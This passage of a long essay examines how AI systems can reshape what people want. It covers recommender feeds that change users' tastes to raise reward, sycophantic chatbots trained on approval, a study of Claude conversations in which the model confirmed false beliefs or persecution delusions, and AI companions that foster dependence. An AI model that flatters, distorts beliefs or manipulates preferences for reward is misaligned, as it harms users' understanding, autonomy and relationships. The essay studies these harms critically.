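In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob at first gives the exposure a value of −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further exposure a value of 100. The first two steps cancel out and every later step is a gain, so a system that maximises the sum over three or more steps will always convert him. Yet the original Bob would never have wanted to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them.

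Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. In the feed example, shaping loses 2 points in the first period only, while the gain recurs in every later period. Even if the user's new tastes gave the shaping feed only 5.1 points per period, against 5 for the neutral one, shaping would earn a higher total reward after more than 20 later periods.

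### Whose tastes should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give a system. To apply them to the feed, we also assume that the user's tastes would have stayed the same without the shaping feed, and that the neutral feed counts as doing nothing. Finally, we assume that with her changed tastes she would rate both periods of the shaping feed 9, including the one she disliked at the time.

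| Objective | What it counts | Shaping feed | Neutral feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each period, by the tastes she has then | 12 | 10 |
| Final reward | Both periods, by the tastes she ends with | 18 | 10 |
| Initial reward | Both periods, by the tastes she starts with | 5 | 10 |
| Natural shifts reward | Each period, by the tastes she would have had without the system | 5 | 10 |
| Myopic reward | The next period only | 3 | 5 |
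| Privileged reward | Both periods, by tastes the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Depends on the designers |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how her tastes develop | Ruled out | 10 |
| ParetoUD | The system must do at least as well as doing nothing, by every set of tastes she could have | Ruled out | Allowed |

Real-time reward and final reward both favour the feed that shapes the user's tastes. Final reward favours it more strongly because it uses the user's final tastes to score the whole period, including the time when the feed was still changing them.

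The objectives that favour the neutral feed fail in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers first record his preferences, a system that maximises initial reward will keep him one, and will convert him again if he ever recovers. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An assistant that maximises initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there after he has come to hate it. Natural shifts reward also fails here, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone.

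A myopic system optimizes only for the next step, so it has no incentive to change users' tastes for later gain. But it will still choose bad influence that works immediately, such as clickbait, which gets a click even though it later loses the user's trust. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. Shortening the horizon may therefore prevent slow manipulation but encourage clickbait.

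The last two objectives in the table are the most cautious. In Bob's case, they allow the system to do nothing else. ParetoUD would also forbid the piano lessons, because they are worse than no lessons by the pupil's original tastes. Carroll and colleagues designed it to allow influence that every version of the person would welcome, such as teaching that the pupil values both before and after receiving it. But if a person changes a lot, the different versions may agree on very little.

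Carroll and colleagues keep their examples deliberately simple and assume that the designers know every set of tastes a person could have and how each arises. For a real user, designers would have to estimate all this and what she would have wanted without the system. Even with perfect estimates, they would not know whether the earlier or the later Ana's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no neat solution exists, but they take some comfort in the fact that people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

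### Flattery

Unlike feeds, chatbots get much of their training signal from people who are asked to judge responses. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then ask people to compare the model's responses, train a second model to predict which response people will pick, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that developers now also train on artificial examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central part.

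One well-known result of training models on human ratings is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with people or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. Carroll and colleagues compare this kind of training to final reward. The rater judges a response after reading it, so anything that wins the rater over counts in its favour, including praise, a confident tone or the omission of an awkward fact.

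Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, argue that flattery is harmful because it doesn't vary with what the user does. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot about three drafts of an apology to a friend. If it praises all three, he can't tell from the praise which one the friend would accept. A person might say that the second draft sounds defensive. Compton and Nagendran don't object to warmth when the draft deserves it. Their essay reports no data, and they present the claim that flattery could slow the development of social skills, especially in adolescents, as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

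Some experiments suggest the same. Sharma and colleagues report that, in a study of people's real conflicts by Cheng and colleagues (2025), talking to a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair the relationship. Compton and Nagendran cite a 2026 paper by Ibrahim and colleagues; according to its title, sycophantic AI makes human interaction "feel more effortful and less satisfying over time". If that is right, a chatbot can become more attractive to its users without improving, because talking to people feels worse.

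Compton and Nagendran propose adding a model that predicts how other people would react to what the user says, and judging a chatbot by how a whole conversation turns out instead of by single replies. They admit that users might then learn to please the chatbot instead of other people, and that the chatbot might misclassify one culture's manners as rude.

### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million real consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models classified the conversations, and no person read the transcripts. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

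Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the team mainly looked for the potential for disempowerment:

- Reality distortion potential: the AI might leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
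- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking it whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

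Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use. Users usually took an active part. In cases of reality distortion, they typically asked for confirmation, got it in emphatic language, and built further beliefs on it. In some conversations, Claude told people that strangers or government agencies were persecuting them.

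The team also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and taken actions that did not fit their values in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice will not return to say so.

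To find out whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up in each group with the share in the whole sample.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average for all three |
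| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made distorted value judgements or acted against their own values | Well below average |

The low ratings in the last row offer limited reassurance because the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. People who had come to believe something false mostly kept believing it, and were more pleased than the average user. A thumbs up can therefore come from a user who was helped or one who was misled, so training on thumbs alone would reward both helping and misleading users.

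The study does not show that the disempowering content caused the higher ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who click a thumb may also differ from those who don't. The team found similar patterns across subjects, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects more generous ratings for personal conversations. They also acknowledge that some people may really want to defer to an AI.

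The classifier is another weak point. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a rating within that margin can still label a mild case moderate.

Another of their tests suggests that training on approval need not make this worse. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then picked the best answer to each prompt using a standard preference model, which predicts which response people will prefer. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may be why it did not show the bias found in users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though it did not correct the problem either.

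Ana's case would be hard to detect with these methods. Sharma and colleagues examined one conversation at a time, while her interest in politics faded over three years. Their definition also compares her judgements with her own values. If she still deeply values having a say in government, her opinion that the council should stay closed conflicts with that value, and she counts as disempowered. If she has lost that value too, her opinion and her values agree, and even a classifier with her whole history might find nothing wrong.

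### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI will inevitably influence what people want, and propose rules for how it may do so. A system should try to improve people's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it should not set people's immediate wants against their long-term commitments and values.
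- Reflective endorsement: people should not look back on what happened and wish it had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: it should not move people's preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not increase the factual errors that people's preferences rest on.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

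Reflective endorsement does little to protect people whose preferences have adapted, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences a person ends up with. Ana is glad not to care about politics, so her feed passes their test.

Bounded influence is more useful here. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under the baseline at each point, and limits both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps. Suppose Ana's interest in politics would have stayed at 8 out of 10 under the baseline, but with the feed it falls to 7, 5 and 3 at the end of successive years. The gaps are 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9. If the limit on each gap is 2, the feed exceeds it in the second year, however content Ana is by then. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each gap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula restricts only the size of the gap, so a gap that opened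 overnight would count the same as one that took a year.

But a limit on change protects whatever people would have wanted anyway. An AI adviser that convinced Vasanti that her husband had no right to beat her would have moved her a long way from her baseline and might have reached the limit. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is not good enough where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They suggest that designers could vary the baseline, for example by comparing a teaching system with a human tutor. Whoever chooses the baseline then decides which changes count as excessive, however, and Ana's administration could choose as its baseline a city in which every resident already had a feed.

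### An adviser that asks for reasons

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the philosopher Lang (2025) considers a personal AI adviser that helps users live up to their own aspirations. It would keep one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become. Suppose a user who hopes to be a vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has cooked. The adviser mentions the aspiration, and the user replies that it no longer applies. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user's values may really have changed, or the user may be making excuses.

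An adviser that always holds people to their old values ("dropping anchor") would stop them from growing, while one that accepts every revision ("chasing the horizon") would indulge every lapse. Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user must each give reasons. The adviser can point out that what the user says now conflicts with what they said or did before, and ask what changed. It asks for a fuller explanation when the change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. It can decline to update its model of the user until it gets one, but it cannot overrule the user's decisions.

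A co-reasoning adviser with a long memory could supply what Ana's own reflection lacks. It could remind her that she used to value her vote, and ask whether good services changed her mind or she had just stopped hearing about the council. It would have to compare her views with those she held three years earlier, because they changed too little from month to month to seem to need explaining.

An AI adviser that questions people's values also influences those values. Lang calls this the interference problem and cites evidence that people defer to machines more than they should. If the adviser tells a user that she has never really cared about politics, she may believe it and stop caring. Lang replies that advertisers, campaigns and friends already influence people, usually with less consent, and that users could choose how forcefully their adviser argues. He adds, citing the philosopher Philipp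 Koralus, that many separate advisers would be less dangerous than a single system imposed by the state.

That reply assumes that people can choose among independent advisers, but Ana has only one companion, which the administration provides. Lang also imagines these advisers as commercial products, so companies have a reason to track whether customers return. Awkward questions may lower an adviser's ratings. If its developers train it on those ratings, it could gradually stop asking such questions, for the same reason that Ana's feed stopped mentioning the council.

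### Standards that do not come from preferences

Another proposal is to stop treating users' preferences as the standard. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues argued for this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that this approach would treat AI systems more like tools built for a particular purpose. Each system would follow norms that suit its role and take account of everyone with a stake in it. An AI system in a hospital, for instance, would follow medical ethics as well as its user's wishes.

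A city's news feed could work the same way. Its norms might require it to report every decision about how the city is governed, along with criticism of those decisions, even if nobody rated the reports highly. Ana could still skip the reports, but her low ratings would not remove them from the feed. At least for that kind of news, the feed would no longer shape her by trying to please her, and nobody would need to work out which of her past or present tastes should count.

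Someone still has to settle the norms, and Li warns that if communities do so through discussion, the results will depend on whether they have the institutions for it and on who can take part. The process could therefore deepen existing inequalities. Sen's plan to choose capabilities by public discussion ran into a further problem that also applies here. People may not think to demand what they have stopped expecting, such as political news in a feed.

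## AI companions and the people who are content with them

People can stop expecting company just as they can stop expecting political news. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening and rates it five stars may have found something valuable, or may have given up hoping that anyone will call.

Three invented users all give their companion five stars and say that they are not lonely:

- Ruth is 84 and housebound. Her friends have died and nobody visits.
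- Tom has friends who invite him out. He sometimes goes, but he would rather spend most evenings with the AI.
- Ines moved to a new city and wanted to make friends. She began using a companion in the meantime. A year later she has stopped looking, though her colleagues are as friendly as ever.

Ruth's preference has not adapted. She prefers the companion to silence, as she always would have, and she would switch it off at once for an hour with an old friend. Her five-star rating shows only that she prefers the companion to nothing, so a city that cited it as a reason to end home visits would be misusing it. Tom knows that his friends' invitations are open, so by Elster's reasoning a lack of company cannot explain his preference. Ines's case is harder, because her preference is adaptive if friendship has come to seem out of reach, but not if she has had enough experience of both to learn that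 the AI suits her better.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people with addictions can keep wanting something they like less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether AI companionship can separate liking from wanting in the same way.

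Researchers recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how relationship-seeking the model was by adding a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal activity. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in the relationship, while the least was formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy, and to a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

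In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people coming to like the cold ones. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm model after a month.

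Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. It was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose in every group, fastest with the warm ones. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the median model released in 2025 was closer to that level of warmth than to either extreme.

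In a second trial, 1,506 other people talked to the AI in one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The model's warmth did not significantly affect whether they wanted AI companionship in future. At the end of each trial, participants could stay on, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. In the four-week trial, 44 per cent did, and the odds of staying were twice as high as after a single session.

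Kirk and colleagues also sorted the participants by whether their liking and their separation distress had risen or fallen:

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanted it less | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.0 per cent as showing signs of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group. It was one more for every 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed policy with a cold one.

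It is easy to read too much into the 23.0 per cent figure. It includes people who used the cold versions, and it depends only on the direction of each change, so someone whose feelings barely moved could fall into any of the four groups. Separation distress also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. They may have been sad that something pleasant was ending, as people are at the end of a holiday.

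Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment grows, but they say that in a healthy relationship the growing attachment brings benefits. In their trial, participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by. The warm versions lifted people's mood just after a conversation, though by less as the month went on, and did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people in the single-session trial, so the researchers suspect that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. The comparison between the two trials is weak because people were not randomly assigned to one or the other.

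The trial ran in spring 2025 and used Llama-3.1-70B, which was already far smaller than the leading systems. The participants were paid, did not choose their companion and used it for a few minutes a day. A lonely person who spends hours with a newer system might become more attached or benefit more.

Even the 45.2 per cent who liked and wanted the AI more may not have endorsed it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who came to enjoy talking to an AI character more than to "99% of people" and wanted more of the conversations, but described the experience as being "emotionally hijacked". On Frankfurt's account, the blogger is like an unwilling addict who also enjoys the drug.

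### Two ways to become less lonely

Psychologists commonly define loneliness as a gap between the social connection people want and the connection they have. The gap can shrink because people get more connection or because they want less. If Ines wants ten hours of company a week and has four, the gap is six hours. It falls to two if she finds four more hours of company or if she comes to want only six hours a week. A loneliness questionnaire might record the same improvement in both cases, although in the second she still has only four hours of company.

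This matters less for short experiments. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes in one of several ways and measured their loneliness before and after, on a scale where higher scores mean lonelier:

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting online with another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
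| Using YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, while watching YouTube made no statistically significant difference. The groups were small, with about 50 people each in the AI and human conditions. Fifteen minutes is too short for people to give up on friendship, so the relief was presumably real. In a further study, daily conversations with an AI companion reduced loneliness over a week. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit, and people felt less lonely after talking to the AI than they had expected.

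Longer comparisons with human company are less favourable to AI. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Some texted a student they did not know, some talked to a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot improved people's mood, but only the students who texted another person became less lonely. They were also the most likely to continue their activity after the study ended. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but the students were more likely to return a person's kindness. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it.

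The comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that in a study of this kind the human pairs had met briefly face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The review also cites a six-week study in which students given a companion app designed for well-being improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get the app.

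### Does the wish for human company fade?

Agreeable AI can make people less satisfied with human company without reducing the time they spend in it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others as before. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which explained part of the drop in satisfaction.

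In another of their experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. They also felt less need to talk the problem over with anyone else. Ines could likewise come to see friendship as harder to get than it is, even though nobody has closed it off to her. The effects were small, though, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually stop looking for friends.

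When 500 people chose between the three AI styles, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objective advice.

Studies of everyday use cover longer periods but are less able to separate cause from effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people whose use was heavier and more personal tended to spend less time with other people, and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so the pattern may have arisen because people who were already withdrawing turned to the AI.

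Chatbot use and emotional isolation probably influence each other. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Folk told 404 Media that rising chatbot use had a small effect on later emotional isolation, and that isolation had a similar effect on later use. He would not call this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could explain both.

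Taking the AI away gives clearer evidence. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, half of them for two weeks and half for one day. People in the two-week group became slightly less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended. Their loneliness fell at least partly because they had more company, which is better than becoming less lonely by wanting less of it.

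Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for friendship. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues, and so got company as well as help. An AI can therefore displace human contact even for people who would not call it a companion. But the experiment included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out the most attached users.

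### What contented users describe

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. How long people talked to the chatbot did not predict how lonely they were once the researchers took account of personality, social networks and problematic use, such as feeling low when they could not get access. The researchers sorted the users into seven types. Two of these had similarly high levels of problematic use but differed greatly in loneliness:

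- "Fulfilled dependent users", 18 per cent of the sample, had the longest sessions but below-average loneliness. They had enough human contact and said that the chatbot had improved their dealings with people.
- "Lonely moderate users", 14 per cent, were very lonely, saw few people and preferred chatbots to them.

Tom might belong to the first type and Ines to the second, but a survey taken at one time can't show how anyone came to belong to a type. The types also overlap considerably, so many users would not fit neatly into one.

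In interviews, users often give good reasons for choosing an AI companion. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) spoke to 20 people recruited through Reddit forums. One had had bad experiences with dating and described the AI as good company when "there isn't anybody else here". An autistic user felt safer telling the AI things because people had judged them for saying too much. Others talked to it at two in the morning, when they did not want to wake a friend.

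Some of these users had plenty of contact with people, but not the kind they missed. One, recently divorced, dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work and wanted deeper conversation. Another had lost a father who understood them as nobody else did, and said, "I'm probably never going to have this again". This person had given up an aspiration because of the bereavement, before turning to the AI.

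Some people with AI companions also have close human relationships. Of the 13 people interviewed for *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), five had human partners, and all but one of those partners knew about the AI. Eight described themselves as neurodivergent, and many of them said this was a key reason the relationship with the AI worked for them. For someone who finds ordinary conversation exhausting, human company may require effort that other people don't have to make. The participants in both sets of interviews were active in online communities about AI companions, so we can probably learn little from them about users who drifted away or regret the experience.

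### Cruel companionship and its defenders

The harshest criticism is of the companies. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) adapt the theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which people pursue something they hope will make them happy but that hinders their happiness. They argue that companies sell companion apps as a source of connection, but the apps cannot provide a relationship in which each side needs and supports the other. A company earns more when users stay attached, so it can profit from prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve.

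Muldoon and Parke describe three ways this can happen. Constant affirmation rewards people for confiding in the app, until they rely on it to manage their feelings. The company also has all the control, since it can change the companion's personality or charge for new features whenever it likes. When the makers of the companion app Replika briefly removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users were so distressed that forum moderators posted suicide prevention information. Finally, the app can replace human relationships, so that people lose the skills and patience these require.

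They acknowledge that this does not happen to every user. Their article is theoretical, and its argument from profit shows what companies have reason to do but not how often users suffer from it. The argument also applies unevenly to the three users. Ruth has no human companionship for the app to replace, but she would suffer most if the company shut it down.

Muldoon and Parke also blame governments that have cut mental health services and community life, leaving companies to sell comfort to the people affected. Khader criticised poor women's options without dismissing their judgement. One can similarly say that Ruth was right to choose the companion and that somebody should still have visited her.

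Defenders compare AI companions with what people would have otherwise. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, argues that AI can express empathy without some of the biases that affect people, and that this could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls. In a 2025 essay for the New Yorker, Bloom compares loneliness to pain, which prompts people to act. He thinks it humane to relieve the loneliness of people who cannot act on it, such as the very old or those with dementia, because it only makes them suffer. He worries more about everyone else, because people who no longer feel lonely may lose their reason to seek others out and to learn how to get on with them.

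Bloom's argument therefore supports giving Ruth a companion but is also a reason to worry about Ines. It is harder to apply when nobody knows whether a person could find human company with some help. The people who seem to need a companion most may also be at greater risk. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research which found that heavy and emotionally dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for users who already lack human support.

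The law has so far concentrated on other dangers. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that the companion is not human and that they should take a break. New York requires companies to give users of all ages a similar reminder that the companion is not human. Neither law limits how dependent a company may make an adult. A reminder helps people who have been deceived, but it doesn't help Ines, because she has always known that her companion is a machine.

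### Telling the three apart

Researchers will not be able to distinguish Ruth, Tom and Ines by asking how satisfied they are. A genuine offer of company, such as a weekly visit from someone who shares their interests, would help. Ruth would accept, but Tom and Ines might both decline, so researchers would also need to know what each of them wanted before having the AI companion and what they would want after some time without it.

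| | Before the companion | When someone offers company | After some weeks with company and no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Wanted company but had none | Accepts | No need to test |
| Tom | Had friends and liked quiet evenings | Declines | Goes back to the AI |
| Ines | Wanted friends | Declines, at least at first | Wants to go on seeing people |

The last column combines an offer of company with the block on AI that Zhao and colleagues used. Taking the AI away would be a poor test by itself, because Ines might simply be miserable. It could also be dangerous for someone who relies on an AI companion to get through the night, so researchers would have to reduce its use gradually and provide other support. They should not take Ruth's AI away at all, because her answer to the offer has already settled the question.

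If Ines gave human company a fair trial and then went back to the AI, her preference would look more like Tom's. Anyone who still dismissed it would need a better reason than their own preference for spending an evening differently.

Tom's contentment is weaker evidence of approval than it looks. If his companion agrees with everything he says, his friends may now seem like more effort than they used to, as they did for participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. He could test this by switching to a less flattering model for a few months and seeing whether he accepts more invitations.

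To test whether AI companions make lonely people want less human company, researchers could give companions to a random half of a group of lonely people immediately and to the other half six months later. They would regularly ask everyone how much human company they have and how much they hope for. If hopes fell faster in the first half, the companion would be the likely cause. If they fell equally in both, long isolation would explain it better, since people who spend years alone might also come to prefer being left alone.

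## Bread and circuses: provision and entertainment as pacification

People who lose political power may come to want it less, as people who spend years alone may come to want less company. The Roman poet Juvenal accused his fellow citizens of this in *Satire X*, written early in the second century AD. He describes a crowd celebrating the fall of Sejanus, the emperor Tiberius's powerful minister, and says the same crowd would have hailed Sejanus as emperor if he had won. Romans had once granted offices and armies by voting, he writes, but since losing their votes they had given up any sense of responsibility and anxiously wanted only bread and circuses (mainly chariot races).

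The historian Devereaux (2024) points out in *Collections* that, in Juvenal's account, the Romans lost their votes, then stopped overseeing public affairs, and then wanted little besides food and races. Readers often take "bread and circuses" to mean instead that rulers bribed the Romans into giving up their republic. But Juvenal counts bribes among the people's losses, since nobody needed to buy votes that no longer mattered. His order of events fits the definition of an adaptive preference, because the people's wants shrank only after the option had closed.

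The passage also describes preference falsification. Some Romans hurry to trample on Sejanus's corpse and make sure their slaves see them do it, so that nobody can accuse them of disloyalty. Juvenal mocks the crowd for wanting so little, but he ends the poem by advising readers to pray only for a sound mind in a sound body, which they can give themselves. Elster would call this restraint character planning, because the reader chooses it. Juvenal was a satirist, however, so his contempt for the crowd is poor evidence of what ordinary Romans wanted.

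Rome's grain dole was modest. Under the early emperors, about 200,000 recipients each got five modii (roughly 44 litres) of unmilled grain a month. That came to 60 modii a year, while Devereaux estimates that a household needed between 100 and 200. Julius Caesar, who did much to destroy the republic, cut the number of recipients from over 300,000 to 150,000. Devereaux thinks Romans accepted the rule of Augustus because civil wars, fought on and off from 91 to 31 BC, had exhausted them. If he is right, they gave up their votes for peace, a more serious reason than free grain.

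The French historian Paul Veyne also rejected the idea that Roman gifts and games were simply a device for keeping people out of politics. Elster (1993), in *A Historian and the Irrational*, describes Veyne's *Bread and Circuses* (1976) as a history of a form of patronage that notables, senators and emperors practised throughout classical antiquity. Rich men paid for baths, feasts and shows, and their cities gave them honours in return. Many gave because they enjoyed displaying their rank, or because crowds that had come to expect gifts pressured them. In Rome, the games also brought the emperor face to face with thousands of people who could cheer him or shout demands, which gave them back a little of the political voice they had lost elsewhere.

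Veyne's account allows that benefactors may have pacified the people without intending to. Some Romans believed they did. The orator Fronto, writing about forty years after Juvenal, held that grain and shows were the two main things that kept a hold on the Roman people.

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a mild despotism that might arise in democratic nations. The government would provide for people's needs and pleasures, and would gladly let them enjoy themselves as long as they thought of nothing else. Tocqueville compared it to a parent who tries to keep children in childhood instead of preparing them to be adults. Its subjects might still hold elections, and would console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. So giving Ana her vote back would not satisfy Tocqueville if she used it every few years and left everything else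 to the officials.

### Four mechanisms

Entertainment could make Ana more accepting of the administration in at least four ways, which have different remedies.

| Mechanism | What happens to Ana | Has her preference adapted? | What might reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | She would still prefer an open council, but seldom thinks about it | No | A reminder |
| Good mood | She enjoys her evenings, and rates everything more highly, including the officials | No | A few dull months |
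| Loss of standards for comparison | She no longer hears about cities with councils, and comes to think hers was nothing special | Yes, if she ranks the council lower because it seems out of reach | News of how other cities are run |
| Gratitude | She feels that she owes the officials something for the shows | No | Learning that her own taxes paid for them |

Only the loss of standards for comparison can itself be adaptation, and not always. If Ana has never heard that other cities have councils, she lacks information, as the village women in Andhra Pradesh did. But her preference has adapted if she has stopped wanting a council because nobody she hears about seems able to get one.

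Distraction can later lead to adaptation. If Ana goes three years without thinking about the council, she may come to see it as gone for good and stop wanting it. A grateful person, by contrast, may want the vote as much as ever but feel that demanding it would be rude. Gratitude also differs from a bargain in which residents accept a government in exchange for services, since someone can be grateful for a gift without having agreed to anything.

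### West German television in East Germany

East Germany offers an unusual chance to separate these mechanisms because its people got much of their entertainment from a rival state. Viewers of West German television had little reason to thank their own rulers for it. The broadcasts also showed them how much better West Germans lived, which gave them a standard for comparison instead of removing one. Many scholars had assumed that the broadcasts undermined the communist regime.

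*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used the country's terrain to test this assumption. Hills and distance cut off most of the Dresden district from West German signals. Between November 1988 and February 1989, a state research institute surveyed 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in Dresden and seven other districts. To reassure respondents, the institute had them fill in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put the forms in a sealed urn.

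A direct comparison of viewers and non-viewers showed no significant difference in support for the regime. But discontented people may have been keener to watch, which would hide any increase in support that television produced. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared districts. Among those who answered the question, about 98 per cent watched at least occasionally in the districts with reception, against 32 per cent in Dresden. If average support was 0.10 points higher where there was reception, and television was the only cause, the additional viewers, 66 per cent of the population, would account for the whole gap. Watching would then have raised their support by an average of 0.10 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.15 points.

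These are the estimates after adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations:

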